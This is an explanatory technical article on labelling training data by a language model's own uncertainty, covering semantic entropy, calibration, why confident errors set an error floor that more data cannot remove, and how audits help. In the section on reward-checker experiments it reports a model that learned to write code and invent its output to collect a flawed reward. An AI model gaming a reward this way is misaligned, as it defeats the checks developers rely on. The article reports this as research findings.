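# Confident errors and training labels taken from a model's own uncertainty

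## How a model's uncertainty becomes a training label

Language models learn partly from labels that mark example answers as right or wrong. Normally, a person judges the answer or a program compares it with a reference, which produces a correctness label. Some training methods instead measure the model's uncertainty about an answer, then treat the answer as true if the uncertainty is low and false if it is high. This produces an uncertainty-derived label, which is not checked against the facts.

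Two papers laid the groundwork for using a large language model's uncertainty as a training label. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models can estimate fairly well which of their own answers are right. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) measured a model's uncertainty from a handful of its sampled answers, without labelled data. Both teams tested their uncertainty estimates against known correct answers. Other researchers then used such estimates to train models.

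The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked the same question about the drug's target, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Suppose someone asks ten times and gets G12C six times, G12D three times and an unrelated protein once. Without a reference answer, the label can only be based on this split. The answers disagree a good deal, so the model counts as unsure, and its answer may well enter the training data marked false even though its most frequent answer was right.

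### Five ways to measure doubt

Token probability is the measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.36. Long answers score low because they are long, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction works reasonably well in practice but has little theory behind it. A more serious problem is that token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score of each even though both give the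 same answer.

Measuring agreement between samples doesn't require token probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the usual definition, which is the fraction of n sampled answers that match the most common one. For the sotorasib answers, this is 6/10, or 0.6. Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but it accounts for how the remaining answers are spread across distinct meanings.

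The other two measures ask the model about its own answer. To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and its proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and record the probability the model gives to (A). Without solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding twenty solved examples helped a lot, but those examples state whether each proposed answer was correct, so the version of P(True) that works best depends on some outside checking.

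An even simpler method is stated confidence, in which the model writes a number, such as "90%", next to its answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early version from 2022, in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was fine-tuned to append a probability to each answer. The target probabilities came from the model's accuracy on groups of similar questions. Most later work just asks for the number in the prompt.

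These measures can differ widely on the same questions. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies them to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The model was right 48.0% of the time on factual questions with a single correct answer. The last column below gives its average confidence on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

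| Measure | What it takes | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | One answer and its token probabilities | 77.6 |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers | 51.3 |
| Semantic entropy (converted to a confidence) | Several answers, grouped by meaning | 60.8 |
| P(True) | One answer and a follow-up question | 79.2 |
| Stated confidence | One answer with a number attached | 94.8 |

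The statement "the model is sure" is incomplete without the measure used. In this test, a rule that accepts every answer scoring above 70 would treat the typical answer as true under three of the measures and false under the other two.

### Calculating semantic entropy

Researchers typically first sample ten answers to the same question, with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, high enough for the answers to vary. They usually also generate one answer at low temperature as the model's best attempt. The label applies to this low-temperature answer, and the ten samples are used only to measure the model's uncertainty.

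The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group and "Rome" goes in another. A second language model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used a small one built for the purpose and checked it by hand on 300 generated answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage of text.

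Then the entropy. If p(c) is the share of the samples in group c, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

with the sum running over all the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0. The 6/3/1 split gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30, which is the most that ten samples can produce.

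This is the count-based version from Farquhar and colleagues, which works even when a model's token probabilities are hidden. The original version, from Kuhn and colleagues, weights each answer by its probability. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three separate answers, and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

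Turning an entropy into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) choose the threshold from the entropies themselves. They try possible thresholds and keep the one that splits the entropies into two groups with the smallest total squared distance between each value and its group's average. They label values above the threshold "high entropy" and values below it "low entropy".

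The appeal of this method is that it needs no reference answers, but this also makes each label depend on which other questions are in the set. For example, if six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.03, the best cut falls between 0.90 and 1.61, so the sotorasib answer, at 0.90, counts as true. If the same model gives the same answer in a set of easier questions, with entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.90, the best cut falls between 0.33 and 0.90, and the answer counts as false.

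### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

Every answer falls into one of four positions, whatever the measure and the threshold. Three of the table's examples come from tests by Farquhar and colleagues with Llama 2 Chat 70B, an older Meta model. The Sydney example is hypothetical.

| The model is | The answer is | Example | Uncertainty-derived label | Is the label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Right | Fado is the national music of Portugal, in every sample | True | Yes |
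| Sure | Wrong | The capital of Australia is Sydney, in every sample | True | No |
| Unsure | Wrong | A different function for the protein STARD10 in each sample, none matching the reference | False | Yes |
| Unsure | Right | BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998, in some samples only "1998" | False | No |

False labels come from confident errors, which are wrong answers that the chosen measure scores as certain, and from uncertain correct answers, which are right answers that it scores as doubtful.

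Semantic entropy can miss confident errors even when it is calculated correctly. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. They distinguish these from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions, and state that the method does not help with those. A detector that catches only some errors can still be useful for warning users. But when the method is used to label training data, each error it misses enters that data marked as true.

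Uncertain correct answers have more varied causes. In the BSkyB case, the model had the fact, but the grouping step put the full date and the bare year into separate groups, so the measurement was wrong. In the sotorasib example, the uncertainty is real because the model sometimes produces the wrong mutation, though it produces the right one more often. Better grouping would correct the BSkyB label but would not change the sotorasib label.

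### Calibration and discrimination

There are two standards for a confidence score, and a score can meet one while failing the other.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with more weight on fuller bins.

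Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

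A model that is right on 70 questions out of 100 and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Another model with the same accuracy might report 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, even though its confidence is nearly 29 points too high on average.

The always-70% model can't produce useful labels, because its answers all fall on the same side of any cut. A cut at 98.5% would give perfect labels for the 99-and-98 model, but finding that cut requires correctness labels, and a more natural choice such as 50% would mark every wrong answer as true. So discrimination limits how good the labels can be, and calibration helps in placing the cut when there are no correctness labels. Current models have this problem. In the tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*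 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time.

Real measures come apart in both directions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong discrimination together with poor calibration in several open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement between samples and a signal from inside the model. Their calibration errors lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed far more between its high and low scores. (The calibration figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the tie is less exact than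 it looks.)

A well-calibrated confidence score may still be only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated such a score for a model that was wrong 25% of the time. The score had an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Reducing the error rate among accepted answers to 5% required discarding 52% of the model's valid answers.

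That result is worse than it sounds if the cut is used to label answers. Given 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, it labels about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones true, so the "true" labels are nearly all correct. But it labels the other 39 right answers false along with 23 wrong ones, so most of the "false" labels are mistaken. A looser cut would correctly label many of those 39 answers true, but it would also label more confident errors true.

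### What the labels train

A model's uncertainty can be used to train a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each question, Kossen and colleagues store the activations, compute the semantic entropy of ten samples, and label it high or low. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Once trained, the probe needs no repeated sampling, which makes a query take five to ten times as much computation.

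A confidence predictor can also learn from correctness labels. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to estimate, from the question alone, whether a model will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the reference answer. A question with 20 right answers entered the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The predictor's output looks much like that of a probe trained on semantic entropy, but the training labels differ when a model gives the same wrong answer all 30 times. The correctness labels are then all "I don't know", while semantic entropy would indicate complete certainty.

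A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to score well. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, but a model's confidence scores can replace those choices. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and gets rewards for the results. Some forms use no separate reward model and compute the reward directly from the model's confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The model attempts a question several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. The majority answer becomes a pseudo-label, a model-made label used as if it were the true one. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

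Majority voting rewards the six sotorasib rollouts that answered G12C, although a strict entropy threshold would have marked the same answer false. It rewards the most common answer whether the lead is narrow or the vote is unanimous, so many correct answers are rewarded even when the model is uncertain. But it does nothing about confident errors, and would have rewarded G12D if that answer had led six to three.

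The broadest use is self-training, which means training a model on answers or labels it produced itself, often keeping only the confident ones. The practice predates today's large language models. He et al. trace it to work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Researchers proposed minimising entropy for classifiers in 2004 and training them on high-confidence pseudo-labels in 2013.

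Labels derived from a model's uncertainty are appealing partly because expert labels are expensive. As He and colleagues point out, expert labels also become harder to get at any price as models approach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Uncertainty-derived labels require only questions and computing time, and nobody has to know the answers.

The other attraction is that confidence tracks correctness on average. In the original experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, answers that their largest model rated more likely true than false were right far more often than its answers in general. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy.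 The link also appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open conjectures in geometric analysis before it attempted 87 of them. Its estimates ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.714.

Results vary widely around this average. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia. On school mathematics, where the model answered without showing its working, the AUROC was 0.46, no better than chance. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own answers, as in P(True). The AUROC was 0.886 on difficult science questions and 0.667 on questions written to draw out common misconceptions.

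## Why these label errors do not average out

Training data nearly always contains some wrong labels, and learning algorithms can tolerate many of them. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) corrupted 40% of the labels in an artificial dataset and still trained classifiers that were more than 88% accurate. So if an uncertainty measure gets a quarter of its labels wrong, perhaps a large enough dataset will compensate for the errors.

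Whether label errors average out depends on where they fall. Suppose a training set asks for the capital of Australia in forty different wordings, and the model answers "Sydney" every time. An annotator who knows the right answer but hits the wrong key a quarter of the time will mark about thirty of these answers false and ten true. A learner (any model trained on the labels) can still pick up from the majority that the answer is probably false, and more examples will strengthen that signal. Semantic entropy marks all forty answers true, so the learner has no correct labels to learn from, and adding more wordings answered the same way would not help.

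### Random flips leave the boundary in place

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, given everything the learner can see about it. Let r be the probability that its label flips, the same for every answer. The label "true" can then come about in two ways. Either the answer is right and its label survives, which has probability p(1 − r), or the answer is wrong and its label flips, which has probability (1 − p)r. Adding these gives the probability q that the learner sees the label "true":

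q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

With r at 0.25, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.70, a p of 0.2 becomes 0.35, and a p of 0.5 stays where it is. More generally,

q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

so as long as r is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is. A learner that predicts the likelier label makes the same decision as it would with clean labels. At r = ½ the labels are coin tosses, and above that they point the wrong way.

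Flips at a 25% rate halve the distance between q and one half, so measuring that distance takes about four times as many examples.

Flips can also be more common in one direction, as when an annotator accepts many wrong answers but rejects few right ones. Natarajan and colleagues show that the boundary then moves to a point determined by the two flip rates. A learner can correct for this by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently, provided the rates add up to less than 1.

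### Flips that depend on the answer

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the flip rate vary between examples. This variation alone does no harm. If labels flip 45% of the time on hard questions and 5% on easy ones, the formula above still holds for each question with its own r, and the boundary stays at one half. Problems begin when the rate exceeds one half for some examples.

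Their most general formula has two flip rates for each example x. Call a(x) the chance that x gets the label "false" if it is right, and b(x) the chance that it gets the label "true" if it is wrong. Then

q(x) = (1 − a(x)) p(x) + b(x)(1 − p(x))

Menon and colleagues assume that a(x) and b(x) always add up to less than 1. They point out that if the sum is exactly 1, the formula reduces to q(x) = b(x), which does not depend on p(x).

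Labels taken from a model's own uncertainty violate this assumption. When the model is sure of an answer, the label is "true" even if the answer is wrong, so a is 0, b is 1, and q is 1 for any p. When the model is unsure, a is 1, b is 0, and q is 0. Within each group, the label does not depend on whether the answer is right. The best predictor of these labels is therefore whether the model is sure, and more data only makes a learner better at predicting that.

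*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general limit. It separates examples whose most likely noisy label is correct from those whose most likely noisy label is wrong. With enough data, a learner can get the first group right by ignoring the noise. No method that has only the noisy labels can be relied on for the second group, and the share of examples in this group sets a level of error that more data doesn't remove.

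The share of items whose most likely label is wrong can be much smaller than the share of wrong labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues examined photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, with 40% of the labels wrong. They estimated that the most likely label was wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs, and a simple classifier trained on the noisy labels reached 95.7% accuracy. With ten categories, people's mistakes can spread across the nine wrong labels and leave the right one the most common, but errors in labels derived from a model's own uncertainty do not spread out this way.

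### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and an uncertainty measure sorts the answers as follows.

| The model is | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total | Uncertainty-derived label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 500 | 150 | 650 | True |
| Unsure | 100 | 250 | 350 | False |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | |

The measure mislabels 250 answers, or 25%. A learner that reproduces the labels perfectly catches 250 of the 400 errors and rejects 100 correct answers. It accepts the other 650 answers, of which 150, or 23%, are wrong. Training it on a million more answers with the same proportions would not change that rate.

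Random flips at the same 25% rate would also produce about 250 wrong labels, by marking 150 right answers false and 100 wrong answers true. But right answers would still be labeled true 75% of the time, compared with 25% for wrong answers. A learner could therefore identify all 400 wrong answers, given enough data and inputs that separate right answers from wrong ones.

Even perfect correctness labels won't help if the learner's only input is how unsure the model is. About 77% of the sure answers are right and about 29% of the unsure ones, so the learner's best policy is still to accept the sure answers and reject the unsure ones, with the same 250 mistakes. Correctness labels help when something else in the input correlates with the errors. Suppose 60 of the sure answers concern Australian geography and 45 of these are wrong. With random flips, only 22 or 23 of the 60 would be labeled "true",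 and a learner that uses the topic would start rejecting such answers. Uncertainty-derived labels mark all 60 true, so they would give the same learner no basis for rejecting any of them.

A learner that copies the labels imperfectly might do better than the floor. For example, a small probe may be unable to tell confident errors from other errors, and so reject some of both. Training discourages this by counting every rejected confident error as a mistake. Only a check against correctness labels can show how often a real probe rejects confident errors.

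The standard correction does not help either. In the example, 17% of right answers get the label "false" and 37.5% of wrong answers get the label "true". If flips occurred at random at these rates, the method of Natarajan and colleagues would move the boundary from 0.50 to about 0.60, and the learner would accept an answer only when the probability of a "true" label exceeded 0.60. But here that probability is 1 for every sure answer and 0 for every unsure one, so moving the boundary changes no decisions.

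The guarantee for a recent detector has a similar term that more data can't shrink. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compare the uncertainty at each token of a new answer with a reference distribution. They normally build this reference from answers known to be right, but when they have no correctness labels, they use all the answers, including wrong ones. More data shrinks one term in their bound on the error in the reference, but not the term for the share of wrong answers.

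In their tests, the unlabelled version did about as well as the labelled one. That is not very surprising, because the reference only puts the entropies on a common scale. With either reference, an answer with low entropy throughout gets a low score, so neither version can flag a confident error of this kind.

### What happens in training

Experiments on real models mostly fit this account, although few isolate the cause. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, trained BERT, an older language model, to sort news by topic. When they replaced 70% of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. There were four topics, so the correct one was still the most common label, at 30% against 23% for each of the others. They then used labels from keyword rules on news in Hausa, a West African language. One rule labeled texts "Africa" if they mentioned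 an African country or its capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%.

The study also examined the training loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits each label. With random flips, wrong labels conflicted with the rest of what the model had learned, so the loss separated them from correct labels with an AUROC above 0.9. With keyword rules the separation was much weaker, and BERT learned the wrong labels about as readily as the right ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the datasets differed in much more than the type of noise. The Hausa set had 2,045 training texts and the English news set had 108,000.

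Reinforcement learning is a closer parallel because the wrong labels can come from the model itself. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference answers. Earlier researchers had reported that this did little damage, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier dataset were correct. After they removed those answers, training on the wrong references gave accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, than training on correct references.

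The model also earned a 149% higher average reward on the wrong references. They were answers it already tended to give, so it could collect the reward by carrying on as before. (Majority voting is a somewhat different case, since a wrong majority answer still gives the correct reward of zero to all the other wrong answers.)

Random flips are often milder, but not always. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's 2026 survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They note that of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family,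 mostly on mathematics.

The best-controlled comparison uses sums of decimal numbers, where the correct reward is always known. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted different errors in the program that checked the answers:

- Moderate random flips delayed learning without much effect on the final result.
- Rejecting correct answers that used a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format.
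- Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" made progress stall below the normal level.
- Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" drove accuracy to nearly zero. The model learned to write code and invent its output.

The damage came from wrong answers that were rewarded and that the model could learn to produce, so a pattern in the errors isn't harmful by itself. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. A reward based on the model's own uncertainty can be exploited in the same way, because the model can learn to give the same answer every time.

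Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test for hallucination detectors in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that people checked against source documents, and then made four noisy versions of the labels. One used a language model as the judge. Two used real disagreements among the annotators, either all from selected annotators or drawn at random from the whole group. The fourth flipped labels at random. The judge's labels aren't derived from uncertainty, but their errors also depend on the answer.

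The table shows how well a detector scored against the clean labels after training on each version. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Judge model | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Selected annotators' disagreements | 0.638 | 69.8% |
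| Randomly drawn disagreements | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that example-dependent noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection. The paper's results section reports no significant difference between the two. Random flips lowered F1 the most but did not lower accuracy. The noise levels also weren't matched. Chen and colleagues set the noise at 15%, but elsewhere they give the judge's accuracy on TRIVIA+ as 74.9%, so about a quarter of its labels were wrong.

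This experiment might miss the effect because the detector was wrong on 27% of the answers even with clean labels. An error floor set by the labels makes little difference to a learner that already makes many errors for other reasons. Also, 15% label noise creates a floor only if the errors are concentrated, so that some recognisable type of answer gets the wrong label more often than the right one.

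The results therefore don't show how a stronger detector would perform, and robustness to random label flips can't show this either. Confident errors all carry the label "true", like the forty Sydney answers, so a learner that is better at finding the label shared by similar examples will mark more of these errors as true.

### A test set with the same errors

Developers usually test a detector on held-out answers, which it hasn't seen in training. If those answers are labeled with the same uncertainty measure, the test can't reveal the problem. In the thousand-answer example, a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1 on such a test. Its accuracy would be 75% and its AUROC 0.73 if it were tested against correctness labels.

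A detector that caught all 400 errors and passed all 600 right answers would score only 75% on the same test, because it would disagree with 250 wrong labels. A developer who trusted the test would choose the other detector over this perfect one.

Random flips in a test set lower the scores but do not change their ranking. At a 25% flip rate, the perfect detector would score about 75% and the copy of the uncertainty measure about 62.5%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that independent errors in the correctness labels pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. But if a method and the labels share a bias, such as one related to answer length, the errors can change which method scores highest.

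On TRIVIA+, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested was a language model with the judge's prompt and three added examples. Its F1 was 0.692 on the clean test labels, 0.613 on randomly flipped labels, and 0.929 on the judge's labels. The detector from the table above, which they had fine-tuned on clean labels, scored 0.663 on the clean test labels and only 0.708 on the judge's. The gap between the two detectors grew from 0.03 to 0.22, mostly because the first made the same mistakes as the judge.

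Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used a test set of this kind in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They trained probes mainly on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model, and the same automatic process labelled their 5,000 test answers, without human annotation. The judge's input included the source passage, so these labels do involve an outside check. But a high test score would show only that a probe had learned to predict the labels, and the test would count it as correct when it reproduced the judge's consistent mistakes.

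### What an audit buys

The cheapest way to find the floor is to have people check some of the answers that the measure marks true. Suppose they check 200 confident answers, picked at random from a large supply with the proportions above. They should find about 46 wrong ones, or 23%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200) ≈ 0.058

or about 6 points, so the audit would put the error rate among confident answers between roughly 17% and 29%. That is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one. Halving the margin would take 800 checks.

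It's better to sample only from the confident answers. If the auditors picked 200 answers from the whole set, only about 130 would be confident, and the margin of error would grow to about 7 points. Checking unsure answers too is worthwhile if rejecting a right answer is a serious problem, but it estimates a different quantity.

A clean result is informative too. When Zhu and Kang inspected a final sample of 100 verdicts from the model that had filtered their data, they found no errors, which put the true error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. (If the rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would come out clean only about 5% of the time.)

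An audit this small doesn't fix the training set. If the auditors drew their 200 answers from the 650 in the example, correcting the 46 wrong labels would still leave about 104 confident errors marked true. But the checked answers can serve as a small test set with reliable labels. A learner that copies the uncertainty measure accepts all 200, including the 46 wrong ones. If another detector rejects a clearly larger share of those 46 than of the 154 right ones, it has learned something about correctness that the uncertainty measure missed.

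## How often models are sure and wrong: calibration before and after post-training

In the thousand-answer example, 23% of the model's confident answers were wrong. For a real model, that share depends a good deal on its training. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They then turn this base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for right answers. This post-training makes the model more useful but often makes its confidence less reliable.

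### Early measurements

Kadavath and colleagues tested four pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models gave each letter. Each answer was a single token, so uncertainty about wording couldn't affect the probabilities. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that language models often get wrong.

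Calibration depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. When asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. This overconfidence matters for labelling because a strict cutoff accepts only answers the model rates near 100%.

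They also tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the rewards. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. With two options, this adjustment lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. It doesn't change how the answers rank, so a developer who knew about the problem could get the same labels by moving the confidence threshold instead.

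OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse. The two versions had about the same average score on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its accuracy.

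*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the confidence of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with their accuracy on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. If a developer labelled all these answers true, 7% of the labels would be false for GPT-4 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

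### Why predicting text tends to calibrate a model

Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction is expensive. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers and gives its favourite 70% each time, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

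−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, and no other fixed probability does better. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards its actual success rate.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to meanings. They sample 50 answers, group them by meaning, and measure confidence by how many agree. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on this kind of measure exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower the penalty. An example of such an adjustment is making the top answer less likely wherever its share of the samples is 70%.

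The rest of their account is an educated guess. They assume that a model learns these adjustments during pretraining whenever the adjustments are easy to learn, which they expect to be the case when the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. A model could plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but much less plausibly for a long calculation.

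Nakkiran and colleagues found support for the guess in more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no advantage for larger models. They also trained small add-ons to predict several models' answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

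This pattern did not hold on school mathematics when pretrained models reasoned step by step before answering. They became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by a small margin. With a strict threshold, many of those right answers would be labeled "false".

A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well should hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to false statements that a model cannot distinguish from facts. Birthdays are an example, because they follow no pattern that a model could use to infer a missing one.

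*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make such mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times.

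Labels based on a model's uncertainty may handle many of these errors well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example in which a model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Because the answers differ, semantic entropy would be high, and the label "false" would be correct. But when further training makes a model give the same wrong guess every time, semantic entropy would be low and the guess would be mislabeled "true".

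### What rewards change

Take the same two-answer questions, where the favourite is right 60% of the time, and suppose the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. A developer now gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability m, its average reward is

0.6m + 0.4(1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.2m

Expected reward is highest when m, the probability that the model gives its most likely answer, is 1. If that answer is right 60% of the time, expected reward is 0.52 when the model gives it 60% of the time and 0.60 when the model always gives it. Training for reward therefore raises accuracy, but it also makes all ten samples agree. Semantic entropy is then zero on every question, and 40% of the answers labelled "true" are wrong.

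Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can have a similar effect. It trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This objective doesn't tie the probability to how often the answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration better.

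Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

Fine-tuning can even improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image question-answering models before and after fine-tuning, and it improved on more datasets than it worsened. This fits the theory if the fine-tuning was supervised, as it usually is for such models. Post-training includes too many methods to have a single effect on calibration.

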